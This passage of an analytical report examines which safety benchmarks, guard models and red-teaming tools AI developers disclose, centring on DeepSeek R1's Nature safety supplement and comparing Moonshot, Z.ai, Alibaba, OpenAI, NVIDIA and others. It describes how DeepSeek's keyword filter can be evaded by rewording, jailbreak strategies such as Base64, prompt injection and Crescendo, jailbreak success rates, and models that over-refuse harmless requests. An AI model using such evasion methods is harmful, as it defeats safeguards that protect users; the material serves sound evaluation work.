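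DeepSeek would need tools for each of these steps: benchmarks to measure hacking skill or knowledge of pathogens, scenarios to test whether a model deceives people, and attack methods to test whether the safeguards hold. Chinese- and English-language press accounts of the policy describe these kinds of tests but name no benchmarks, guard models or red-teaming tools.

They name only one outside resource. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI, an organisation that tests models for severe risks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. For now this is only a citation, but it could become much more significant if DeepSeek uses those categories to decide whether to withhold a model's weights. Both organisations are Chinese, so even full use of the framework would not mean that a safety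 resource had passed between China and the United States.

The tiers may be better evidence of cross-border use than the citation is. To place a model in a tier, DeepSeek has to know how the strongest open-weight and closed models perform in the same risk area, and the leading closed models are American. Using public benchmarks for which other developers have already published scores is cheaper than testing all of these models privately, and easier to defend to outsiders. So the policy gives DeepSeek a practical reason to use some of the same tests as American developers, but doesn't require it to. ChinaTechNews notes that the tiers rest on expert judgement and have no fixed numerical limits.

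DeepSeek has also promised that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. That would improve on the V4 card, but DeepSeek could keep the promise without naming any tools. It could apparently just say that it had tested the model in all four areas and found the risk acceptable. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis of safety margins for its most capable models either.

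The stricter tiers may not apply to DeepSeek's models for some time. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the August version of V4-Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested. Under the new rules, such a model would probably be in L1 for every area, so DeepSeek could release its weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

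The four risk areas also leave out much of what developers use open safety tools for. Guard models and datasets such as BeaverTails mostly deal with everyday harms, including harassment, self-harm and ordinary crime. DeepSeek could follow the policy fully without disclosing which data it used to train its models to refuse such requests, or which classifier filters its chatbot. V4.1-Pro, which DeepSeek had promised in September, may be the first large release to show how much detail the new statement contains.

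## What did peer review make DeepSeek reveal?

DeepSeek published its fullest account of its safety work in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1. The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) includes a safety report of about eleven pages, none of which was in the January preprint. The report names six public benchmarks and two American judge models, and it explains how the filter around DeepSeek's chatbot works.

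DeepSeek used fewer outside tools than it named. It ran only two of the six benchmarks, rejected one of the judge models, and built the filter around one of its own models.

### What the referees asked for

R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, reports that after comments from the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, clarified what kinds of data it had trained the model on, and added information about safety.

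One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers routinely share this kind of information. Another, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). Nature's editorial that week, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), invited other developers to do the same.

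DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, contrary to what media reports had suggested in January. It did not publish the training data, and Tunstall said he couldn't be 100% sure that DeepSeek's claim was true.

DeepSeek did at least part of the work for its safety report after releasing R1. The report includes a comparison that uses scores DeepSeek copied from a Stanford website in April 2025, three months after the release. DeepSeek gave no dates for its other tests.

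### How the filter works

The risk control system, DeepSeek's filter around its hosted service, works in four steps:

1. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of words that often come up in unsafe or ethically difficult conversations.
2. If a word matches, the software puts the user's question and R1's answer into a fixed review prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3.
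3. V3 analyses the answer and lists the numbers of any rules it breaks, or returns −1 if it breaks none.
4. The system uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

The filter acts after R1 has answered, so a user may see a harmful answer before it disappears. The keyword check covers only the user's message, so a harmful request that contains none of the listed words would never reach V3, however harmful the answer was. DeepSeek did not publish the list, so outsiders can't tell how easy the check is to evade.

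DeepSeek published the whole review prompt, which contains 11 rules. The first warns V3 about jailbreaks, role-play and leading questions, and tells it to mark an unsafe answer as a violation even if the answer carries a disclaimer. Other rules cover discrimination, crime, self-harm, invented private data, and medical, legal or financial advice. Some requirements are less common in American classifiers: answers must comply with "local policies", must not predict earthquakes or stock market crashes within the next six months, and must not teach users how to get around network restrictions.

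DeepSeek uses V3 as a guard model here, although it could have downloaded a version of Llama Guard for free. V3 is DeepSeek's own general-purpose model and is far larger than Llama Guard, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time. DeepSeek says only that it chose V3 to balance effectiveness and efficiency. The keyword check presumably keeps the cost down, since V3 reviews only the conversations that match.

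China's rules may have given DeepSeek another reason to prefer V3. An American guard model comes trained on its maker's categories, so DeepSeek would have had to adapt it to those rules. With V3, it could add a rule by writing a sentence in the prompt. DeepSeek recommends this design to other companies that run R1, partly because they can write their own safety standards into the prompt.

This is the clearest evidence about guard models in any DeepSeek document, and it is evidence against DeepSeek having adopted an outside one. The model that reviewed answers for R1's hosted service was Chinese and in-house. DeepSeek could still have used an outside guard model elsewhere, for example to compile the keyword list or clean training data.

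Publishing the prompt also made it a small open safety tool. An American company that hosts R1 could copy it, change the rules and run it on any capable model.

### Six benchmarks, two of them run

DeepSeek ran only two of the six benchmarks itself, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. It copied the scores for the other four from HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard. A reader could easily assume that DeepSeek ran all six, because it introduces them together as datasets that it selected.

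SimpleSafetyTests contains questions about illegal items, physical harm, scams, child abuse and suicide. BBQ tests for social bias. Anthropic Red Team consists of attacks that Anthropic collected while testing its own models. XSTest checks whether a model answers harmful questions and refuses harmless ones.

| Tool | Makers' countries | What DeepSeek did | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | US and Britain | Copied Stanford's scores | Scored by a third party |
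| BBQ | US | Copied Stanford's scores | Scored by a third party |
| Anthropic Red Team | US | Copied Stanford's scores | Scored by a third party |
| XSTest | Italy, Britain and US | Copied Stanford's scores | Scored by a third party |
| Do-Not-Answer | United Arab Emirates and Australia | Ran it by the official method | Run |
| HarmBench | US | Ran it with a different judge | Run with changes |
| HarmBench's Llama 2 judge | US | Tried it and replaced it | Run |
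| GPT-4o | US | Judged HarmBench answers and in-house tests | Run |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | Reviewed answers in the filter | Deployed |

HarmBench is therefore the one American safety benchmark that DeepSeek clearly ran on R1. GPT-4o is also American, but a funder of open safety tools couldn't count it because it is a commercial product. DeepSeek trusted Stanford's results enough to publish four copied sets of scores, but its staff may never have downloaded BBQ.

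Press coverage blurred this distinction. Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek did in-house red-teaming based on a framework from Anthropic. The only Anthropic items in the safety report are Claude, which DeepSeek tested for comparison, and the Anthropic Red Team dataset, for which the scores are Stanford's.

### A new judge for HarmBench

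DeepSeek ran HarmBench itself, though it could have copied a fifth set of scores from HELM's safety leaderboard, which also includes that test. It found that the test's judge, a model based on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, gave unreliable results, so it used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o instead.

This complaint is good evidence that DeepSeek used the original judge, because it could hardly have discovered the problem otherwise. But DeepSeek published neither that judge's scores nor any examples of its mistakes, so readers can't tell whether using GPT-4o instead raised or lowered R1's score. R1's score also can't be compared with HarmBench scores from elsewhere, including Stanford's 0.68 for DeepSeek V4.

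The change of judge also replaced a free tool with a service that OpenAI controls. Anyone who has downloaded HarmBench's judge can keep using it, but OpenAI can cut off access to GPT-4o. DeepSeek had already had trouble with access to an OpenAI model. It says elsewhere in the supplement that o1 was hard to reach from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores for o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek must have found a way to run o1 later, since it reports the model's results on its own unpublished safety questions.

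These are DeepSeek's HarmBench scores, along with each model's average over the six benchmarks. Higher is safer.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 67.0 | 91.5 |
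| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 35.0 | 85.9 |

R1 beats Claude on average with the filter but comes last by more than five points without it, entirely because of its HarmBench score. DeepSeek gives only one score per model on the other five benchmarks, so its averages can't reflect any difference the filter might make there. It also doesn't say whether Stanford tested R1 through the hosted service or from downloaded weights.

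DeepSeek counted every refusal by the filter as a safe answer. That is reasonable for a harmful request, but it means that blocking more conversations can only raise the HarmBench score. DeepSeek reported no test of how often the filter blocks harmless conversations.

DeepSeek blames R1's low score on questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 did not refuse to write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and the judge marked this as unsafe. DeepSeek adds that R1 consistently did well on other kinds of safety questions.

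Copyright can explain only part of the gap. Of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, 100 concern copyright. DeepSeek doesn't say how many prompts it used, but all ten of its HarmBench scores, including two for R1 with its reasoning hidden, are consistent with a test of 300 prompts. If it used 300, R1 must have failed about half of the other questions to score 35, even if it failed every copyright question. The new judge may also have made the copyright results look worse. HarmBench's official method compares the answer with the protected text, so a model that invents lyrics passes. DeepSeek's explanation suggests that its judge instead penalised R1 for not refusing.

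R1's visible reasoning was another source of failures. When DeepSeek hid it, the unfiltered score rose from 35 to 58, so in roughly a quarter of cases the unsafe material was apparently only in the reasoning. DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep its whole response harmless, including the reasoning, but this part of the training seems to have worked poorly.

### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek also built its own safety test, which it uses to monitor the overall safety of its models. The company explains that results from public datasets are hard to combine because the datasets cover different areas and differ in language, size and scoring. The in-house test probably matters most in DeepSeek's daily work, and the public benchmarks may have been mainly for comparison with other companies.

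The test covers 28 topics in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. The topics include cults and superstition, threats to national security, and marriage ethics. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each topic and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across the two languages.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into three classes, using different instructions for different topics. An unsafe answer breaks ethical or safety standards, a safe answer engages with the question and warns about the risk, and a rejection declines to answer. DeepSeek prefers safe answers to rejections because users learn something from safe answers. It compared a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgements, and they agreed more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o also showed no obvious bias towards its own family of models, since it marked 22% of an earlier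 GPT-4o's answers as unsafe, the second-highest rate among the unfiltered results.

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 templates, instructions meant to trick a model into answering, and randomly combined them with the same questions. The table shows the percentage of answers in each class, and the remaining answers were safe.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Rejected, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
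|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

On plain questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but made rejections about five times as common. On questions about crime, 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter and 28.9% were unsafe without it, the worst rate of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek's claim that R1 deals exceptionally well with questions about crime is therefore true only of the filtered service.

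The jailbreak results are more extreme. R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. The filter reduced this to 4.3% by rejecting nearly everything, so only about 8% of the answers were both safe and informative. On the filtered service, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers less often than plain questions did. Perhaps the templates contain words that trigger the keyword check, or V3 applied the rule about manipulation.

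Cisco researchers had found the same weakness months earlier. In February 2025, they reported that all their jailbreak attempts on DeepSeek had succeeded, according to *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). Their result is far closer to DeepSeek's figure for R1 alone than to its figure for the filtered service.

DeepSeek says open models such as its own and Qwen are more exposed to jailbreaks than closed ones because people run them without a filter, but openness can't be the main reason for R1's high unsafe rate under jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 is also open, and its rate was 29.7%, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 30.4%. R1's was nearly three times as high. DeepSeek's advice that companies hosting R1 add a filter is sounder, because R1 badly needs one.

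DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, using language models with human correction. It translated the full set only for widely used languages and a sample for the others, for 9,330 questions in all. It scored the results as

$$\text{score} = s + 0.8\,r$$

where *s* is the percentage of safe answers and *r* the percentage of rejections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 88.3, V3 with the filter 86.5 and R1 with the filter 85.9. Without the filter, V3 scored 75.3 and R1 74.2, close to GPT-4o's 75.2. The formula is generous to refusals. A system that refused every question in every language would score 80, more than R1 without its filter.

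These in-house tests don't show how DeepSeek obtained its 2,232 jailbreak templates. DeepSeek says it developed the collection, but that is a lot to write from scratch, and people have shared jailbreaks online for years. It may have taken some from an American red-teaming tool without naming the tool. DeepSeek mentions HarmBench's attack software when describing the benchmark, but doesn't say it used the software on R1.

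### Safety data in R1's training

In the supplement's training chapters, DeepSeek gives more detail than in the preprint but does not name any safety dataset. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 12,000 questions about harmlessness, alongside general questions on subjects such as writing and role-play. Two reward models scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. DeepSeek trained each on ranked answers that models had written.

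DeepSeek doesn't say where the 12,000 questions came from. They could come from its staff, its users or a public collection such as BeaverTails. It also doesn't identify the models that wrote the answers for the harmlessness data, or the people or models that judged them. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge the safety tests and might have used it here too, but it could equally have used V3 with a prompt like the one in the filter, or a guard model.

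Between two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 worked examples. It groups them into mathematics, code, science, logic and general subjects, without a separate category for safety. Its reports from early 2024 did include a safety category. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, so some safety examples may be among the 178,000 labelled as general.

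Some of R1's safety behaviour may have come from American models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it built R1 on V3's base model. Those answers probably included refusals. DeepSeek says it did not add them intentionally, so this would be American influence on a Chinese model but not the adoption of a tool.

A second problem is that the web text could also contain the safety benchmarks. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten words with its test questions, including six million mathematics texts, but it doesn't say whether it did this for the safety benchmarks. It also warns that the method misses paraphrases and that R1 may have been trained on benchmarks from before 2024. At least four of the six safety benchmarks are from before 2024.

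The safety report covers only R1 and V3. DeepSeek had also released six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, which it trained to imitate R1's answers. Many people who run "R1" on their own computers are using one of these. DeepSeek reported no safety results for them, and it did not train them with reinforcement learning, so they never went through the stage with the harmlessness reward model.

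### Criticism of the paper

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition of its transparency index, gives DeepSeek no credit for the safety tests. It lists R1's risk evaluations as "Not disclosed", though it cites the *Nature* supplement as a source on training data and cost.

The zero is still defensible because the index gives the point only to developers who test for risks before release and publish the results at release, and DeepSeek published its results eight months late. But the note beside the score is wrong, and a reader who relied on it would miss all six benchmarks. Stanford's sample of a perfect answer for this item is a set of HarmBench scores.

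Several other zeros are harder to dispute. DeepSeek didn't name any outside organisation that tested R1 before release, and it didn't set a level of risk at which it would hold a model back. It also didn't publish enough for others to repeat its safety tests. The supplement ends with sample prompts for the knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, but not for the safety tests. Outsiders have the filter's review prompt, but not the 1,120 questions, the jailbreak templates or the instructions for GPT-4o as a judge.

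A researcher in AI governance published a longer critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained it in an essay, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The researcher's main complaint is that the supplement counts the mathematics problems and coding tasks in the training data but doesn't say where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it was biased or under copyright. This criticism applies especially to the safety data, for which DeepSeek gives little more than a number. The researcher proposes a standard template for documenting sources, which would reveal any public safety dataset DeepSeek had used.

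The essay calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all of it is static, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. DeepSeek could answer that it tried more than 2,000 jailbreaks, and that R1 without the filter did so badly on them that a cleverer attack would hardly have changed the conclusion. The objection is more serious for the filtered service. Its 4.3% figure comes from templates written in advance, but a real user can reword a request until it gets past the keyword check. An adaptive attack, like those in HarmBench, would have tested this.

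Kambhampati told Science News that a fixed set of questions can't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it from training. The same doubt applies to the public safety benchmarks, though less to DeepSeek's unpublished questions.

The essay's last complaint is that the paper never discusses who is responsible when R1 produces something harmful. DeepSeek's terms of use, which Stanford CRFM quotes, make users alone responsible for what they do based on the model's answers. That answers the question in DeepSeek's favour for its own service, but gives little guidance to a company that downloads R1 and offers it to the public without the filter.

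## Which tools do other Chinese and American developers name?

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, tested Kimi K2 in July 2025 with Promptfoo, a free American red-teaming tool, and published the scores. Apart from DeepSeek's HarmBench results, this is the clearest case of a Chinese developer running an American safety tool on a chatbot. A year later, Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 had no safety section.

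Other developers in both countries are just as inconsistent in naming their tools. The comparison below covers three Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba) and six American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI). It uses recent documents where possible and adds older ones that name more tools, which makes naming look more common than it is. It includes nothing from Google, and for xAI and for Alibaba's chatbots it relies on other organisations' notes about the developers' documents. Nine developers chosen this way can't show how often companies name their tools.

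### Moonshot's tests with Promptfoo

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) has about two pages on safety and names Promptfoo, a tool that builds each attack from a plugin and a strategy. The plugin generates requests of one kind, such as hate speech or questions about weapons, and the strategy determines how they are delivered. Moonshot used 47 plugins in five groups: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. A few seem designed for businesses, including one that checks whether a chatbot endorses a competitor.

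The basic strategy sends the request unchanged. Base64 encodes it as a string of letters and digits. Prompt injection adds instructions meant to override the model's own. An iterative jailbreak keeps rewording the request, and Crescendo starts with harmless messages and escalates.

Moonshot generated three prompts for each pairing of plugin and strategy, or six if the pairing worked in both English and Chinese. People also reviewed the answers, and one reviewer handled all the cases in a test set. Moonshot ran the same tests on three other Chinese models. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of attacks each model passed.

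| Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, basic | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Crime, iterative jailbreak | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Crime, Crescendo | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| Harmful content, iterative jailbreak | 92.2 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Harmful content, Crescendo | 64.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| Security, iterative jailbreak | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 78.0 |

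The scores for crime under iterative jailbreaks all fit a test of 66 prompts, six for each of the 11 crime plugins. If that was the size, Kimi K2 beat Qwen3 by only three prompts, which could be chance. Its lead over the DeepSeek models is too large to be chance, and DeepSeek's report in *Nature* later showed the same weakness in R1 without its filter. Moonshot also published bad results for its own model, which tied for last place in two of these six rows.

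Moonshot's list of Promptfoo plugins includes other public tools, such as HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and CyberSecEval, Meta's test of cybersecurity risks. But at three or six prompts per strategy, Kimi K2 can have faced only a few dozen prompts from HarmBench, which has 400 text behaviours. Moonshot also gave no separate HarmBench score. Someone who searched the report for "HarmBench" could easily mistake this much reduced version for a full run.

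Promptfoo uses language models to write attacks and grade answers, and Moonshot did not name the ones it used. Moonshot did acknowledge that human review is subjective, that plugins meant for agents with access to outside software have limited relevance to a plain chatbot, and that some attacks lost their meaning after several rounds of rewording. A model could then pass because the harmful request had become nonsense.

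### What Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists results on 45 benchmarks, none of them a safety test. Its footnotes are very detailed about the tests it does include. For example, they name the agent software used for most of the coding scores and identify Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for a test of tool use.

The only safety-related figures in Moonshot's card are about American models. Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark has 80 tasks, some of which concern cybersecurity or safety, so Moonshot counted how often rival models declined them. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and fell back to another model on 13. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard accounted for ten refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused three tasks. Moonshot gave no such count for Kimi K3.

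Moonshot also published a technical report in July 2026. It is 47 pages long and includes an evaluation of hacking ability, according to study notes by Diogenes / Oratis in *Kimi K3*. According to a summary by arxiviq in *Kimi K3*, the model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests that involved taking control of an operating system's core. These tests measure the model's ability to help an attacker, not whether it refuses to.

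Neither summary mentions Promptfoo, and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) does not discuss safety. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot dropped Promptfoo, since a summary of a long report about architecture could easily leave out a red-teaming tool.

Outsiders have tested Kimi K3 much more openly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi about its own models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2 despite the name. The institute ran Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 88 English safety tasks as its own models. It used the libra-eval testing framework, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, and collected 16,458 scored answers per model. It also tested all these models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as agents on 311 tasks, including malicious requests, hidden instructions and harmless work. These results put Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai at the "scored by a third party"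 level, but give no information about the tools those companies use.

### Z.ai and Alibaba

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, used the same public test, *SafetyBench* (2023), in two reports. The test comes from Tsinghua University, where Z.ai began. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on seven subjects, including mental health, illegal activities and privacy.

*ChatGLM* (2024), Z.ai's report on GLM-4, uses a Chinese subset of the test that leaves out highly sensitive questions. Hosted services tend to block such questions, and each company's filter works differently, so including them would have made the models harder to compare. Z.ai found GLM-4 about as safe as Claude 3 Opus.

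Z.ai's next safety section is a single paragraph in *GLM-4.5* (2025). GLM-4.5 scored 89.87 overall, against 90.48 for Kimi K2 and 89.71 for GPT-4.1. GLM-4.5's highest score was 96.67, on physical health, and Z.ai acknowledged that the model needed to improve on unfairness and bias.

By then SafetyBench could hardly separate the leading models. GPT-4 had already scored 89.0 in 2023, when Z.ai's ChatGLM2-lite scored about 76 and random guessing 36.7. Like RewardBench, a multiple-choice test measures only whether a model recognises the safe answer. The paragraph is still very good evidence of uptake, because Z.ai named the test and published its scores, and multiple-choice questions don't need a judge model that Z.ai could have failed to name.

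Z.ai was vaguer about training. It wrote that it checked each of GLM-4's training samples for safety during alignment and removed any that posed a risk, but it didn't name a classifier or say whether people did the checking. An open guard model would have been useful for this job.

The main results table in *GLM-5* (2026) has 21 rows and no safety test. The closest is CyberGym, which Z.ai treated as a coding benchmark. Z.ai did name several American judge models for its capability tests. GPT-5.2 graded a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro graded one of tool use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked through websites built by GLM-5 to check that they worked. Z.ai also compared Claude's verdicts with those of human experts on 130 items and found that they agreed on 94%. Z.ai clearly has access to American judge models and is willing to disclose that it uses them.

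Alibaba's chatbot cards seem to contain less. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety of retrained models, lists details from the cards of 14 small models, including whether each has a safety note. The entry is "No" for both Alibaba's official Qwen3-1.7B and someone else's retrained version, although the retrained version's training dataset is named "sft-harm-data", which hints at safety work.

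Alibaba named far more tools when it documented its guard model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* names HarmBench and the other American test sets that Alibaba ran, and its bibliography also lists SimpleSafetyTests and ShieldLM, a guard model from Tsinghua. The cards for Alibaba's chatbots mention none of these tools.

Alibaba also has a second family of guard models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, an eight-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict in its first token and can then explain it. Alibaba could filter its hosted chatbots with either family or with something else, since a company that builds a guard model doesn't necessarily use it.

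### OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss has a much longer safety section than any of the Chinese reports above, but it relies heavily on in-house tests. OpenAI used a standard set of requests for forbidden content and a harder set, "Production Benchmarks", which imitates real use with longer, less straightforward conversations. The score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy.

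Both gpt-oss models scored within one or two points of OpenAI's o4-mini on the standard set and generally did much better on the harder one. The smaller model did worse than o4-mini on violent and illegal requests. These results can help a company choose between the two sizes, but they give no information about anyone else's tools, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without OpenAI's prompts and grading models. OpenAI also used the public test StrongReject, but substituted its own prompts and graders.

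Anthropic named Gray Swan as the source of its automated attacker, but this is more like hiring a specialist than downloading a free tool.

xAI relied more on public tests, and an outsider could look up all four of those that the Future of Life Institute lists for Grok 4.1.

Meta advises people who build products with Llama 4 to pair it with Llama Guard 4, but this doesn't establish that Meta uses Llama Guard 4 in its own chatbot. For the older Llama-3.2-1B, the safety note in *Safety Direction Adapter* reads "Yes. Meta default safety", which doesn't name a tool.

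### Developers that publish their data

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its models' training data as well as their weights. Its report *Olmo 3* names the safety tests and the judge, which is the institute's own guard model, WildGuard. *WildGuard* (2024) explains that the model decides whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether an answer is a refusal. The institute scored some of Olmo 3's tests by whether WildGuard judged the answer harmful, and others by whether it judged the answer a refusal.

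One of these tests, WildJailbreak-Test, contains harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which a model should refuse, and harmless prompts that resemble them, which it should answer. One model that the institute tested for comparison scored 99.6 on the harmful prompts but only 5.7 on the harmless ones, so it was refusing nearly everything.

Anyone can download WildGuard and mark the same answers again, which isn't possible with OpenAI's unnamed graders. But the institute made both WildGuard and several of the tests, and it trained WildGuard on data it had collected alongside one of them, WildGuard-Test. WildGuard and that test may therefore share blind spots. The *WildGuard* paper warns that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

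WildGuard is also a rare example of a named guard model in a live system. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an earlier model from the institute, with WildGuard protecting it. While reviewing the participants' reports, the researchers discovered that the setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a problem, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo could still answer, so jailbreaks worked more often. A card that named WildGuard but left out this setting would have made the system look safer than it was.

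NVIDIA was equally open in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It tested the model on AEGIS, its own safety dataset, and used the AEGIS classifier as the judge. NVIDIA made that classifier by training Meta's Llama Guard further on its own risk categories (12 or 13 of them, depending on the passage). It also scanned the model for weaknesses at several stages of development with Garak, an open red-teaming tool, but summarised the results only as "nominal to good".

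NVIDIA's newer documents are less complete. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA says it wrote safety examples for the model and then removed unsafe answers with "a content-moderation classifier", which it doesn't identify there. The classifier may well have been one of NVIDIA's own. In the same chapter, NVIDIA names Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the model it used to translate its training examples into six languages.

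NVIDIA's report on a new guard model, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), cites Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and XSTest. NVIDIA says it can't release some of the training and test data because of licensing and privacy restrictions.

### The documents side by side

The table uses the six levels of use from the first section. "Run on a guard model" means the developer tested a safety classifier, not a chatbot.

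| Developer | Model and document | Tools named, with level of use | Tools left unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 2025 report | Promptfoo (run); HarmBench, CyberSecEval, Do-Not-Answer (run with changes) | Models that wrote the attacks and marked the answers |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 2026 card | None | |
| Z.ai | GLM-4, 2024 report | SafetyBench (run with changes) | Check that removed risky training samples |
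| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, 2025 report | SafetyBench (run) | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, 2026 report | CyberGym (run, as a coding test) | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-1.7B, card | None; no safety note | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, 2025 report | HarmBench (run on a guard model); ShieldLM (cited) | |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, 2025 paper | StrongReject (run with changes) | Grading models |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 summary | Gray Swan's attacker (run) | |
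| xAI | Grok 4.1, evidence gathered in 2026 | WMDP, VCT, CyBench, MASK (run) | |
| Meta | Llama 4, web page | Llama Guard 4 (recommended to users) | |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4, 2024 report | AEGIS dataset and judge, Garak (run) | |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 report | None for filtering safety data | Classifier (used in training) |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 guard model, 2026 report | Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, XSTest (cited) | Some training and test data |
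| Allen Institute | Olmo 3, 2025 report | WildGuard as judge, HarmBench, WildJailbreak-Test, WildGuard-Test (run) | |

### Is thin disclosure a Chinese trait?

The most recent Chinese documents contain less about safety. The model cards for Kimi K3 and Qwen3-1.7B have no safety section or note, and GLM-5's main results include no test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute gave Chinese developers lower grades for risk assessment than most American developers.

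Part of the contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document. Moonshot's card for Kimi K3 is a README with no safety section, and OpenAI's README for gpt-oss has no safety section either. Comparing Moonshot's README with OpenAI's separate paper would exaggerate the difference between the two companies.

The contrast between Chinese and American developers nearly disappears when it comes to naming tools. Moonshot disclosed its red-teaming tool, while OpenAI did not disclose its grading models. Z.ai and NVIDIA are a closer comparison because both described removing unsafe material from a model's training examples. Neither identified the classifier or other method that decided what was unsafe, so readers can't tell from these descriptions whether either developer used a guard model.

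Among the Chinese developers, whether a document names a public safety test depends at least as much on its date as on the developer's country. Z.ai named SafetyBench in its 2024 and 2025 technical reports but had no safety test among the main results in its 2026 report on GLM-5. This is the strongest example because all three documents are of the same type. DeepSeek also named a public safety test in its first report, then named none until it submitted R1 to *Nature*. Moonshot may have stopped naming them too, though its K2 report and K3 card are harder to compare.

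These changes also make it unlikely that the Chinese companies have a fixed rule against naming foreign tools. Moonshot named Promptfoo in 2025, and Z.ai still named American judge models in 2026.

### Do longer safety sections name more tools?

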